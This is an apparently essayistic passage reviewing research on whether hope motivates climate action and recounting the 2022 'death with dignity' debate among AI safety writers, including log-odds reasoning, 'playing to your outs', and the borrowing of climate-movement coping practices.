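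Van der Lugt's distinction also clarifies some of the earlier disputes. Mann objects to fatalism, though he often describes it as gloom. Jensen is as gloomy as anyone but isn't a fatalist, because he thinks people can save the salmon. Bendell is fatalistic about industrial society but not about his neighbours. But a campaigner who follows van der Lugt's advice to expect nothing may stop checking for results, and then she can't tell a tactic that is working slowly from one that will never work.

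Scranton, whom Malm had attacked, answered the optimists at length in *Impasse* (2025). He doubts the story of progress in which people understand a problem, agree on a plan and solve it. He thinks climate change is too large and complex to fit that story, and that those who keep telling it can't see their situation clearly. He recommends an "ethical pessimism", in which people accept limits on what they can know and control but still keep their obligations to one another. Boyd wants a better catastrophe and thinks organisers can help bring it about. Scranton is much less sure that anyone can steer events on that scale, so he is pessimistic about the usefulness of plans as well as about what will happen.

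That is a disagreement about facts, with practical consequences. If Scranton is right, a person with ten free hours a month should spend most of them helping people near her. But large plans have sometimes worked. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer is recovering. Solar power has grown faster than almost anyone planned for, which supports Scranton's view that people can't foresee the future but undermines his pessimism about it.

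## What studies of climate hope have measured, 2012 to 2026

Jensen thought hope keeps people passive, while Gessner thought people need it to act. In 2012 the Swedish psychologist Maria Ojala published one of the first studies that could help decide between them. She surveyed 723 Swedish teenagers who lived with their parents and 381 young adults who had left home. She asked how hopeful they were about climate change, where their hope came from, and what they did to save energy at home.

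Ojala distinguished constructive hope, which accepts that climate change is serious, from denial-based hope, which rests on the belief that it isn't. *Hope Is Important for Engaging Young People in Environmental Issues*, a summary from NAAEE, an association of environmental educators, lists three sources of constructive hope: finding a more positive way to look at the problem, for instance by noticing that public awareness has grown; trusting technology or environmental organisations; and trusting that ordinary people like oneself can make a difference.

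In both groups, people with more constructive hope saved more energy, even after Ojala controlled for their values, knowledge, gender and social surroundings. People with more denial-based hope saved less, although with the same controls this link was clear only among the teenagers. So Jensen and Gessner may each be right about different people, and a survey that asked only "Are you hopeful?" would not distinguish between the two kinds of hope.

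Ojala's study can't establish whether hope led the teenagers to turn off the lights or turning off the lights made them hopeful. Switching off a lamp also takes little effort and carries little risk, so the result may not apply to people deciding whether to block a bridge.

### Raising hope with a short text

To test whether hope causes action, researchers have to make some people more hopeful than others and compare the groups. Van Zomeren, Pauls and Cohen-Chen (2019), in *Is hope good for motivating collective action*, did this in three online experiments with 1,020 Americans between 2016 and 2018. Each participant read one of two short, randomly assigned texts about the target of limiting warming to 2°C. One text called the target possible and the other called it nearly impossible. Participants then rated their hope and their intentions to take part in collective action, such as joining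 a protest.

In the first experiment, average hope was 4.43 on a six-point scale among those who read the encouraging text and 4.16 among the rest. In the third, the averages were 5.08 and 4.87 on a seven-point scale. The second took place shortly after the United States announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris Agreement, and the text had no reliable effect on hope. The encouraging text did not make people more willing to act in any of the three experiments. Van Zomeren and colleagues concluded that hope about the climate probably helps people manage their feelings but doesn't mobilise them.

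Van Zomeren was blunter in Mindwise's *Does it help to hope (in the context of climate change)?*, calling hope "overrated" and writing that it makes people feel better without making them act. The experiments support only part of this, because they didn't measure whether people felt better. *The direct and indirect effects of climate anxiety on psychological distress*, a study in several Arab countries, suggests that hope may have some connection with distress. It found that lower hope accounted for a modest part of the link between climate anxiety and distress.

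The two texts differed mainly in the forecast they gave, so these were experiments on optimism. On that reading, the results fit Havel's and Macy's views fairly well. People who had just read that the target was nearly impossible were about as willing to protest as people who had read that it was within reach. If willingness had depended heavily on good odds, it should have been lower in the first group. The results also count slightly against Mann's view that gloom keeps people from acting, although a paragraph on a screen is a weak substitute for years of gloomy news.

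Cohen-Chen and van Zomeren had earlier tested whether people need hope before confidence in their group can motivate them to act. *The Role Of Hope In Promoting Participation In Collective Action*, published by Science Trends, describes three experiments on this, one of them set in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The idea is plausible because even a capable group has little reason to act if it thinks it can't succeed. The 2018 results supported it, but the climate experiments did not show the same pattern.

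### Correlations between hope and engagement

*Hopium or empowering hope* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023) is a meta-analysis of 46 studies from 38 articles. Its measures of engagement included eating less meat, talking about the climate, lobbying officials and supporting climate policies. Across the 39 studies that allowed a comparison, the average correlation between how hopeful people were and how engaged they were was *r* = 0.18.

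A correlation, *r*, describes how closely two measurements go together. It runs from −1, where one always falls as the other rises, through 0, where they have no linear relation, to 1, where they rise in perfect step. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one measurement that goes along with variation in the other:

0.18² ≈ 0.03.

The correlation between hope and engagement is 0.18, so differences in hope go along with about 3% of the differences in engagement. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 people with above-average hope would also have above-average engagement, compared with about 50 if the two were unrelated.

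The average hides large differences between kinds of hope. The last column below applies the same calculation to each.

| What people were hopeful about | Studies | *r* | Above-average engagement, per 100 people with above-average hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions they could take, alone or with others | 7 | 0.40 | 63 |
| A goal or solution | 13 | 0.26 | 58 |
| A message they had just seen | 9 | 0.25 | 58 |
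| Life in general | 3 | 0.20 | 56 |
| Climate change in general | 9 | 0.13 | 54 |
| The problem not being serious | 5 | −0.40 | 37 |

Ojala's distinction between hope about taking action and denial-based hope fits these results well. The first correlates with more engagement and the second with less, equally strongly. Even so, 37 of every 100 people with a lot of denial-based hope would be more engaged than average, so asking people what they hope for would not reliably identify the activists.

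Some of the 0.40 correlation may come from how researchers word their questions. One hope scale, used in *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents*, includes the statement "I am willing to take actions". People who agree with it will also tend to say they intend to act, so part of the correlation between such a scale and action comes from asking nearly the same question twice.

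Researchers also disagree about whether it matters if hope is a thought or a feeling. Ojala's review, *Hope and climate-change engagement from a psychological perspective* (2023), reports that hope as a way of thinking is consistently associated with engagement, while results for hope as an emotion vary. The meta-analysis found no reliable difference, with correlations of 0.14 for thinking and 0.18 for feeling. Ojala attributes the varied results to whether hopeful feelings come from constructive or less constructive sources, which is consistent with the table.

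### Other explanations for the correlations

A link between hope and action could mean that hope leads people to act or, as Thunberg said in Stockholm, that action produces hope. Zeier, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *A glimmer of hope*, report that doing something for the environment increases people's positive emotions after they have faced an environmental threat. Ojala likewise says in her review that collective action can lead to constructive hope. Geiger and colleagues found some weak evidence against the explanation that action produces hope, but all the purely correlational studies they reviewed measured hope and engagement at a single time, so it is very hard to establish which came first.

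A third factor could also produce both hope and action, such as a person's belief that they can have an effect, which psychologists call "efficacy". For example, a woman who learns that her city council reads every letter about bus routes might become more hopeful and write one, but she might have written it even if the news hadn't changed her mood.

In the first experiment by van Zomeren and colleagues, hope had a small positive correlation with willingness to act, 0.19. But when the researchers compared people who were alike in moral conviction, anger, attachment to others who shared their opinion, and belief that their own contribution counted, the more hopeful were less willing to act. The same comparison gave a weaker negative result in the second experiment, which could have been due to chance, and in the third, hope made no difference.

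Moral conviction was much more strongly correlated with willingness to act than hope was, at 0.47 to 0.52 in the three experiments compared with 0.27 at most for hope. Havel would have expected this, since he thought people should work for something because it is good. But the same caution about cause and effect applies, because people may come to see the climate as a moral matter after a friend takes them to a march.

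### How much engagement rises when researchers raise hope

Geiger and colleagues also examined 24 studies that tried to raise hope, in 33 different ways. To compare results on different scales, they used a measure called Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average with the hopeful message − average without it) / standard deviation.

The average effect on engagement was *d* = 0.08, or 8% of a standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. If someone picked one person at random from each group, the one who had received the hopeful message would be more engaged about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if the message had no effect. The margin of error ran from 0.002 to 0.17, so the true average could be practically zero.

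The most common kind of message said that society can deal with climate change. Twelve messages of this kind had an average effect of 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Two messages about what the reader could personally do had an effect of 0.18, just short of statistical significance. Three messages that promised to keep the environment as it is had an effect of about −0.19. But those studies compared them with warnings of severe damage, so the warnings may have motivated people while the promises did no harm.

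Two longer programmes, a training course for environmental educators and a climate simulation, had by far the largest effect, 0.49. This might encourage advocates of workshops like Macy's, since both programmes involved far more than a minute's reading, but neither study had a control group. Each compared participants before and after the programme, and people who join a training course may already be about to do more.

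A supporter of hope could reply that the effects on engagement were small because the messages hardly raised hope. They raised it by an average of 0.31. If hope caused engagement as strongly as the average correlation suggests, the expected effect would be

0.31 × 0.18 ≈ 0.06,

which is close to the 0.08 that the studies found. This is a fair defence, but it makes a further prediction. The messages that raised hope most should also have raised engagement most. They did so only as long as Geiger and colleagues included one extreme result, from the educators' training. Without it, the relation sloped slightly the other way and could easily have been chance.

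The same arithmetic shows that the 2019 experiments could have detected little. In the third and largest, the encouraging text raised hope by about 0.19, and hope had a correlation of 0.27 with willingness to act. Even if that correlation were entirely due to hope's effect on willingness, the text would have raised willingness by only about 0.05. Researchers would need more than 12,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small, but this experiment had 494. The null results therefore show that short texts do little, but not what a large and lasting change in hope would do.

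### Imagining good and bad futures

Many campaigners think people will work harder for a future they can picture. *Can you picture it* (Troy, Norman and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with 382 American adults, using preregistered hypotheses. Participants read a blog post about a dark climate future in 2040, a bright one, both, or handwashing, which served as the comparison. In the bright future, people had come together, burning fossil fuels could be illegal, and animals had legal protection.

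None of the climate posts reliably raised intentions to act. The post about a bright future made readers reliably more hopeful than the one about handwashing only if they already had above-average faith in collective action. Hopeful visions may therefore work best on the people who least need them. Readers also disagreed more with the bright-future post, which scored 3.57 on a seven-point scale of disagreement, compared with 2.86 for the handwashing post. Troy and colleagues more or less acknowledge that few people would argue against handwashing.

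In *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All* (Daysh, Thomas and colleagues, 2024), participants chose three pictures and spent at least three minutes describing a future in which people had dealt with climate change, or one in which they hadn't. In the first study, those who described the good future averaged 4.01 out of 7 on willingness to act, compared with 3.63 for a control group that went straight to the questions.

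The preregistered second study did not replicate this result. Describing a good future again raised hope, but it also lowered fear. Both emotions were associated with greater willingness to act, so the two changes roughly cancelled out. In both studies, fear correlated more strongly with willingness to act than hope did (0.48 against 0.18 in the second). *Pro-Environmental Behavior and Climate Change Anxiety, Perception, Hope, and Despair* (Leite, Lopes and Pereira, 2023) similarly found that anxiety explained people's environmental behaviour in Portugal better than hope did.

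In the second study, another group spent a few minutes writing about the present state of the Earth. They were less hopeful than people who had written nothing, but more willing to act (3.93 compared with 3.35). Macy and Johnstone's first step is to take a clear view of reality, which is roughly what this group did. The result is what one would expect if people can act well without feeling hopeful, but it is only one comparison, and participants reported their intentions just minutes after writing.

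Experiments that lower hope do not simply reverse these effects. Muradova and Beauvais (2025), in *Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour*, had people in Britain and the United States play a game in which they lived through climate crises as their future selves. The game left players sadder and more hopeless but did little to change their support for climate policies or their willingness to sign a petition. In the trial with 932 adolescents, a positive video raised scores on several statements about hope, including one about knowing what to do about climate change, but not on one about being willing to do it. The differences in behavioural intentions could have been due to chance.

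### Mixed feelings and other people

Much larger experiments suggest that hope works better when combined with other feelings. In *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions* (2026), Danielle Goldwert, Sara Constantino, Jaroslaw Kantorowicz and colleagues tested 17 ways of encouraging climate advocacy among 31,324 Americans. The most consistently effective one stressed both what people can achieve together and how good it feels to take part. It increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points, considerably more than the meta-analysis's results for hopeful messages would suggest.

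The preprint *Emotional Complexity Drives Collective Climate Action* examines which emotions the 17 approaches evoked. Advocacy rose most where people felt both negative emotions, such as anger and guilt, and positive ones, such as hope and pride. A second experiment, with 1,986 people, tested emotional content and the message that action can work separately and together. The combination had the strongest effect. This refines the earlier results, since the bright blog post offered people a pleasant picture but gave them little to be angry about and no specific task.

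Most people can feel both hope and fear about climate change. In *Understanding what Australians find fearful and hopeful about climate change*, Mackay, Klas and colleagues (2026) asked 299 Australians about both, and 288 described fears while 266 described hopes. The mixture of grief and determination that people reported after Macy's workshops may be fairly ordinary.

Hope about taking action may also come more from friends than from messages. *With a little help from my friends* (2025) surveyed 887 people online and found that those who received practical or emotional support were more inclined to take civic action. Statistically, their greater hope about acting accounted for the link. A field study of 84 environmental educators and 520 of their contacts had mostly similar results. Both studies are correlational, and keen activists probably attract supportive friends. But if support does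 produce this kind of hope, organisers would do better to drive nervous newcomers to meetings than to send them hopeful articles.

### Measuring hope as a practice

Some writers overstate what this research shows. *From eco-anxiety to eco-hope* refers to "extensive evidence" that hope nurtures activism. *Hope in the Climate Crisis* (O'Callaghan, Bhullar and colleagues, 2025), the registered plan for a new review, says that the effectiveness of hopeful messages "remains unclear", which is more accurate, at least for messages. The studies do give campaigners fair reason to believe that raising hope won't usually make people complacent, unless the hope comes from playing down the problem.

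Hardly any of this work tests hope as a practice. Most of the questionnaires measure how hopeful people feel or what they think is possible, while Kaba describes hope as a discipline that someone chooses every day, however she feels. A committed pessimist who attends every meeting could score low on many of these scales. Researchers would then count her as evidence that people can act without hope, even though she would be a model of hope in Kaba's sense.

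A useful study would test whether people who learn hope as a practice keep acting for longer than similar people who don't, especially after a defeat. Researchers would have to record people's forecasts, feelings and hours of work separately, and keep in touch with those who quit. Redefining hope as a repeated choice to act would not be enough alone, because hope and action would then go together by definition.

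The existing studies are badly suited to testing how hope affects committed activists over time. Only three of the 46 in the meta-analysis collected data more than once. Only one sampled committed climate activists, members of Extinction Rebellion in Britain, and most of the rest used students or the general public. A hopeful message that has no effect on people outside the movement might still help, or irritate, a tired campaigner in her fifth year, most of whose friends have left.

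Graham and Mujcic (2025), in *Hope and the Life Course*, followed 25,000 Australian adults for 14 years. People with high levels of hope later had better health, jobs and well-being, and they recovered faster from bad events. This somewhat supports the idea that hope helps people persist, but the study concerned hope about life in general, and health and earnings are poor predictors of whether someone will keep going to climate meetings.

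None of these studies concerns AI, and Geiger and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other issues. The teenagers in Ojala's research could save energy at home right away, but someone who fears AI has no obvious equivalent. Writing to legislators and supporting regulation are more similar across the two issues. The distinction between kinds of hope probably matters at least as much for AI as for climate. A man who is hopeful about AI because he thinks extinction is science fiction has little reason to hand out leaflets. A survey that measured only whether people were hopeful would group him with Laiba Rehman, who hands out leaflets because she thinks there is still time.

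## The 2022 argument over "death with dignity" in AI safety

People who worry about AI have argued about hope mostly from their own experience. One of their best-known arguments began on 1 April 2022, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced on the forum LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "death with dignity". He wrote that nobody was going to solve alignment, the problem of building powerful AI that does what people intend. He argued that since survival was out of reach, people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity. The post drew more than 500 comments.

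In the post, an imaginary questioner asks Yudkowsky whether dying with dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight. "Don't be ridiculous," he answers, since giving up would hardly improve the odds. Emotional hope means feeling good about one's plan regardless of one's forecast, and he wanted readers to manage without it. "Don't invest all your emotion in a reward you probably won't get," he wrote, and told them to care about dignity instead, because that was something they could get.

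### Which parts were jokes

The post's April Fool's Day date and its ending left readers unsure whether it was serious. The last questioner asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke, and Yudkowsky replies, "Why, of course!" Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, later posted an explanation that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares both endorsed. He said that only the title and that last exchange were jokes, the title because neither a gloomy forecast nor a way of coping with one is a strategy, and the exchange because it pretended that the rest of the post was a joke. According to Bensinger, everything else was Yudkowsky's honest view, although he didn't mean "0%" literally.

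Yudkowsky published his "death with dignity" post on April Fools' Day, but Jeffrey Ladish, who wrote a reply called *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, had heard him say nearly all of it on other days.

Bensinger also said that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its researchers to share Yudkowsky's forecast or his attitude. In a survey he ran a year earlier, five of them put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, so three of the five gave humanity about a one-in-three chance.

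Yudkowsky described the joke at the end of the post as an easy line of retreat for readers who might panic. The joke fits badly with the rest of the post, where he tells people to speak plainly and not to comfort one another with lies. Some sympathetic readers remained unsure how seriously to take the post. *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for the non-religious winter gathering Secular Solstice, quotes it at length, but the speaker admits to this uncertainty and offers the post to the audience as "an option".

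### Measuring dignity in bits

Yudkowsky gave dignity a unit. If *p* is humanity's chance of survival, the odds of survival are *p* divided by 1 − *p*, and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit:

log odds = log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Going from 1% to 2% changes the odds from 1:99 to 2:98, and going from 50% to 67% changes them from 1:1 to about 2:1. Both changes add about one bit, but the first adds 1 percentage point and the second adds 17.

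| Chance of survival | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 10% | 18% | 8 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Yudkowsky pictured success as an S-shaped curve, flat at the bottom and steep in the middle, and he thought the world was at the bottom. A researcher there might double humanity's chance of survival from 0.001% to 0.002% and see no progress, because both figures round to zero. On a log-odds scale, the curve becomes a straight line and the doubling appears as a gain of one bit.

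Bits also add up, so seven projects worth one bit each would raise the chance of survival from 1% to 56%. If any one of them fell through, the chance would reach only 39%. Dismissing the first project because it added a single percentage point would therefore underestimate its value alongside the others. Yudkowsky agreed that enough bits would mean survival, but he told readers not to get their hopes up.

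Unlike Havel, Yudkowsky judges work entirely by how much it improves the chance of success, changing only the scale used to measure that improvement. By his definition, an effort that doesn't change the odds earns no dignity, however good it is.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher whose plans the post had dismissed as hopeless, disagreed with most of its factual claims and disliked most of its wording. But he liked the measure, because people with very different forecasts can agree on it. He imagined a great success on an important technical problem that might lower his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Christiano would say the risk had halved, while Yudkowsky would say it had barely moved. In bits, the improvements are 1.2 and 1.0, so they would nearly agree on how much the work had achieved.

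Another commenter explained this without logarithms. Two people survive a plane crash at sea and know that land lies to the west, but not how far. The optimist expects to see it soon, and the pessimist thinks it is a thousand miles away. They can agree on how far they have swum and which way to go, but they may disagree on whether to keep swimming, and counting bits can't resolve that disagreement.

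### How log odds depart from expected value

Expected value depends on the gain in percentage points. With eight billion lives at stake, each point is worth 80 million lives on average. One bit of log odds adds about one point when the chance of survival is 1%, and about 17 points, or 1.4 billion lives, when it is 50%. The bit gained at 1% is worth far less, but still an enormous amount. The work can therefore be justified without log odds, though they may help someone who accepts the justification and still can't make herself care about one percentage point.

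Yudkowsky wrote that he had fought hardest when survival looked closer to 50%, because effort mattered more on the steep part of the curve. He had burned himself out to some degree and was now taking some time partly off. Adjusting his effort to the odds was sensible, but it is expected-value reasoning rather than counting bits. If he had valued every bit equally, exhaustion would have been his only reason to slow down.

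Treating log odds as the real goal can also lead to bad decisions. A commenter compared a flat 0.5% chance of survival with a coin toss between 0.1% and 1%. The coin toss is better, since its average is 0.55%. But its average log odds correspond to a chance of only 0.32%, so someone maximising average log odds would choose the flat 0.5% and make extinction slightly more likely. Although the post is about facing the truth, someone with this goal who had to take the coin toss would prefer not to learn the result, because learning it would lower their log odds on average.

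Yudkowsky answered that in the long run people should try to maximize the plain probability of survival. He meant log odds as a short-run guide for when that probability is very low and people expect many more chances to raise it. He compared people in that position to a gambler offered a 51% chance of doubling her money and a 49% chance of losing it all. A single bet has a positive expected value, but if she stakes everything ten times in a row, her chance of having any money left is about 0.1%. She does better to bet a fraction of her money each time.

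This answers the objection by turning the measure into a rule of thumb. The rule weakens as time runs out, because someone with one opportunity left should do whatever is most likely to work.

### Comfortable improbabilities

Yudkowsky was especially worried about a way of reasoning he had seen in people with clever plans. Suppose a researcher's plan will work only if some unlikely thing is true. She tells herself that if it is false, everyone will die anyway, so she may as well assume it is true. She has adopted a comfortable improbability, an unlikely assumption a person makes because the alternative is unbearable.

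One such assumption might be defensible, but people seldom stop at one. She might assume that governments will cooperate, that companies will obey them, that the first dangerous system will give a clear warning, that today's safety methods will work on it, and that there are ten years left to prepare. If each has a 30% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is

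0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024.

Two assumptions reduce the probability of the world she is planning for to 9%, three reduce it to less than 3%, and all of them together reduce it to 0.24%. Yudkowsky thought that people who reason this way usually don't notice each assumption they make, let alone count them.

The calculation treats the assumptions as independent. Companies are more likely to obey if governments cooperate, so the true figure may be higher than 0.24%. It can't be higher than 30%, but a researcher who has lost count of her assumptions won't know where in that range it falls.

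He also thought such plans were worse than they look. In a new and unforgiving field, he wrote, a plan that seems to have a 40% chance of working has no chance in practice. He offers no data for this, and it is best read as a warning against overconfidence. His point about harm is more persuasive. Someone who answers every criticism with "otherwise we're doomed anyway" has no way to discover that her plan is dangerous, and the plan may take money and people away from work that would help in the world she lives in.

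Yudkowsky thought the worlds where humanity survives mostly contain people who kept facing an unpleasant reality and trying to improve their chances, until something unexpectedly went right and they had the resources and sanity to use it. This was his answer to the argument that people should plan for those worlds because all the value lies in them. He thought such planners pictured those worlds wrongly. Nobody can say beforehand where an opening will appear, so a person who relies entirely on one particular miracle will probably miss it. He also thought people shouldn't expect an opening, because surprises usually make things worse, as when a rocket explodes sooner than its engineers feared.

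This is plausible, but nobody can check it, and it leaves out worlds in which alignment turns out to be fairly easy and people survive without being especially ready. A pessimist should give those worlds some weight. Suppose she is 90% sure that the chance of survival is 1%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 50%. A project worth one bit adds 1 percentage point in the first case and 17 in the second, or about 2.6 on average. Roughly two-thirds of that average comes from the possibility that she is too pessimistic. She can take this into account without adopting a comfortable improbability, as long as she still treats the 50% figure as only 10% likely.

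Yudkowsky rejected comforting lies for a similar reason. If campaigners exaggerate the odds to raise money or keep people calm, nobody will believe them when an opportunity does appear.

### The charge of giving up

A commenter called AI_WAIFU rejected the whole attitude with an expletive, and wrote that trying to help humanity die with dignity was emotionally "tantamount to giving up", whatever the odds. AI_WAIFU would work harder for a wonderful future than for dignity, and did not want to survive and then remember having settled for less. The commenter also thought the post would probably push people into "ineffective doomerism", and proposed instead to think carefully, make a plan, play some anime soundtracks and get to work.

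Bensinger read this as a claim about psychology that didn't dispute Yudkowsky's forecast. AI_WAIFU and Yudkowsky both wanted people to think clearly and keep working, but they disagreed about which attitude would get people to do so. Yudkowsky had defined dignity so that no one could earn it by giving up, but a definition in the middle of a long post won't remove the associations readers already have with the word.

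Readers reacted in opposite ways. One wrote that the post had helped convince them that nobody knew what to do, and they set aside four days that month to work on alignment. Another said it had brought them to tears, and asked for guidance on how to live with the idea that humanity is doomed. People who comment are not a random sample, so these reports can't show which reaction was more common.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* disputes the forecast instead. Its author decided to write publicly after the post appeared, and thought that near-certainty of death was wrong and would be "very damaging" if widely adopted in the community. If the forecast is too pessimistic, most people never needed the new attitude. Bensinger himself said that most full-time alignment researchers had a far lower p(doom) than Yudkowsky. A researcher who puts the risk at 20% doesn't need a substitute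 for hope of survival, because she expects to survive.

Yudkowsky still uses the language of dignity. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, he writes that going insane because the world is ending would be beneath his dignity. When journalists ask how he copes, he sometimes answers that he remembers it's not about him.

### Playing to your outs

Ladish agreed with Yudkowsky's strategy but thought it had the wrong name. When he searched for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. He preferred "outs", a term from the card game Magic: The Gathering that his friend Eli Rose had suggested. A player's outs are the few draws that could still win her the game, and when she is far behind, she should plan around them instead of trying to limit her losses.

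Suppose a card player will lose on her opponent's next turn unless she draws one of two cards from her 30-card deck. She has one draw left, so her chance is about 7%. She should plan around those two cards, even if that leaves her helpless after drawing any of the other 28, since she would lose with those anyway. She can do this without believing that she will draw one of the two.

Ladish argued that a person can feel hope and still give a low probability of success. "Hope and long odds aren't mutually exclusive," he wrote, which is consistent with most philosophical accounts of hope. He enjoyed thinking about a glorious future, and focusing his emotions on it helped him get up in the morning. Yudkowsky had advised people against focusing their emotions this way.

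The card player can safely bet everything on an unlikely draw because she knows all her outs and has nothing to lose if they don't come. People working on AI can't be sure that either is true of them. One commenter wanted anyone who adopted the phrase to imagine somebody screaming at them that they would never know all their outs. Someone who plays to the outs she can think of may ruin others she hasn't noticed. Another commenter pointed out that one out may be that the next few turns go less badly than the player fears, in which case desperate moves would lose a game she could have saved.

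Yudkowsky's later work suggests how easily people can underrate an out. In 2022 he wrote that AI risk was not primarily a political problem, because if the more careful companies held back, another would destroy the world perhaps a year later. One commenter disagreed and thought government policy had a better than even chance of working if people seriously tried it. Yudkowsky has since written a book with Soares for the general public. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he calls for a law to halt the escalation of AI capabilities and put the most expensive chips under international supervision. Such a law may never pass, but he now thinks it is worth a great deal of effort.

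Ladish knew that life is more complicated than Magic. He wrote that playing to one's outs might mean spending most of one's time looking for them, such as new alignment methods, talented researchers or policies that would buy time. He admitted in the comments that he didn't know of any outs. This bothered another commenter, who felt that the phrase gave people the illusion of a strategy without directing their attention anywhere useful. A hundred people who each followed it separately might end up working against each other.

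A defender of "dignity" thought the word gave better guidance. When two plans both seem to leave no chance of survival, a person may still be able to tell which is more dignified, much as a programmer who can't find a bug can still tidy her code. This helps only if her sense of dignity follows the odds, and Yudkowsky's examples make that doubtful. He wrote that it would be "a better look on our tombstone" if a company's managers had heard a heroic warning and gone ahead anyway, but a warning that everyone ignores barely improves the log odds of survival. The example resembles the moral exhibitionism of which Kundera had accused Havel.

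Ladish conceded that his phrase might also encourage comfortable improbabilities, and he told readers not to adopt them. He distinguished them from things that must work for humanity to survive. Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, so he thought it legitimate to work on one of them even while expecting the others to fail.

The arithmetic is the same as before. If survival requires five independent steps and each has a 30% chance, the total is 0.24%. But the person working on one of those steps admits this, while the clever planner acts as if her five assumptions were settled. If the worker raises her step from 30% to 60%, she doubles the total to about 0.49% and adds one bit. Ladish's distinction is sound, but it relies on people to judge correctly which steps are necessary, and a person who loves her plan will easily believe that humanity can't survive without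 it.

Both men rejected violent plans, which they thought would fail. A commenter still worried that a few readers could take the phrase as permission for desperate acts and do more harm than the many it encouraged would do good, because it is much easier to invent a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem. Ladish called this a legitimate concern, but said people drawn to such plans tend to be bad at carrying them out.

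### Using whichever attitude works

Bensinger loved both the post and AI_WAIFU's reply. He thought Yudkowsky was trying to stop people from losing sight of reality and AI_WAIFU was trying to stop them from losing motivation. He thought different people need different warnings, and advised them to try several attitudes and keep the ones that worked for them.

The same person may also need different attitudes at different times. One commenter thought that going through something like mourning in October 2017 had been important, but didn't want to be in that mood hour to hour while working. Macy's workshops similarly move from grief to action.

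Bensinger's advice is hard to apply because people have to judge what works. Someone who has come to believe something comforting but improbable will probably feel energetic and report that her attitude works very well. She could check by writing down her forecast before she tries a new attitude and comparing it with her forecast a few months later. If the number has risen without new evidence, the attitude has changed her beliefs as well as her mood. Someone who takes pride in facing grim facts should make the same check, because she may be slow to raise her forecast when the news is good.

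## How AI safety writers have used hope since 2023

After Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post, so many people published their own ways of facing doom that they became hard to track. Scammell and DivineMango (2022) collected dozens of these essays in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*. The expanded edition of April 2023 also includes meditation guides and the fees of therapists familiar with alignment. Scammell and DivineMango describe "being okay" as a decision to go on living while facing the problem directly. Ideally, they write, this wellbeing would last even if the chance of solving alignment dropped to zero.

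This will be familiar to readers of Havel or Macy, but neither of them is on the list, and nor are Solnit or Kaba. Its recommendations include broadly Stoic advice, Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction novel, and C. S. Lewis on how to live with the atomic bomb. AI safety writers seem to have developed most of their ideas about hope independently.

### What came from the climate movement

Two readers recommended climate writers in the comments under the list. One, a former climate activist, said the movement had nearly destroyed itself through burnout before it learned to treat mental health as part of the work. This reader advised activists who find one kind of necessary work miserable to do another kind that the campaign also needs, and said that people who organise buddies, chocolate and counselling should be valued as much as those who make the posters. With that kind of support, the reader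 wrote, hundreds of protesters held by police for a day without food can end up having a potluck in the middle of the station. The reader also said that activists need an "active hope" that doesn't depend on thinking they will probably win, and quoted Solnit at length. The other reader suggested adapting Macy's despair work to AI, but warned people to filter out some of the 1970s vocabulary.

Some people have promoted courses and workshops as well as books. *Active Hope for EA Burnout* recommends a free seven-week Active Hope course to effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited time and money. Its writer, who works on extinction risk from AI, had heard about the course from a fellow Buddhist and had finished only the first week. A commenter replied that they had run more than 15 hours of Active Hope workshops and had thought about how to adapt them for "an orthodox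 AI safety audience". They had also written a guide for people who attended a workshop at a gathering of LessWrong readers in 2022. In April 2025, Severin's *Offer* advertised Active Hope workshops to AI safety organisations for €10 to €100 an hour, but the advertisement doesn't show how many booked one.

The purpose of the exercises has changed. The course is meant for people who feel helpless and do nothing, like Jane in Macy and Johnstone's book, while the AI safety versions are for people at risk of burning out, who may need rest more than a reason to act.

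A few climate activists have taken up AI. Daniel Thorson, who had been active in Extinction Rebellion (XR), discussed existential risk from AI in *Giving Birth to an Alien Intelligence*, an episode of the Accidental Gods podcast. Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) is a media volunteer's account of marching through London that February with Pause AI and other groups. She thought XR's three demands suited AI well, with strong safeguards replacing emission cuts. Afterwards the marchers held an assembly about their fears and hopes. When a passing lawyer asked about her biggest fear, she began with the energy and water that data centres use. She doesn't mention extinction or XR's old argument that action begins when hope dies.

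The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in Berkeley where people who made videos about romance novels, tech tips and climate change got advice on telling the public about rogue AI. One panellist was Jeffrey Ladish, who had once urged people to "play to their outs", meaning to act on whatever chances of success remain. The organisers wanted the videomakers for their skill with an audience, and there is no sign that anyone asked those who covered climate change how they kept going.

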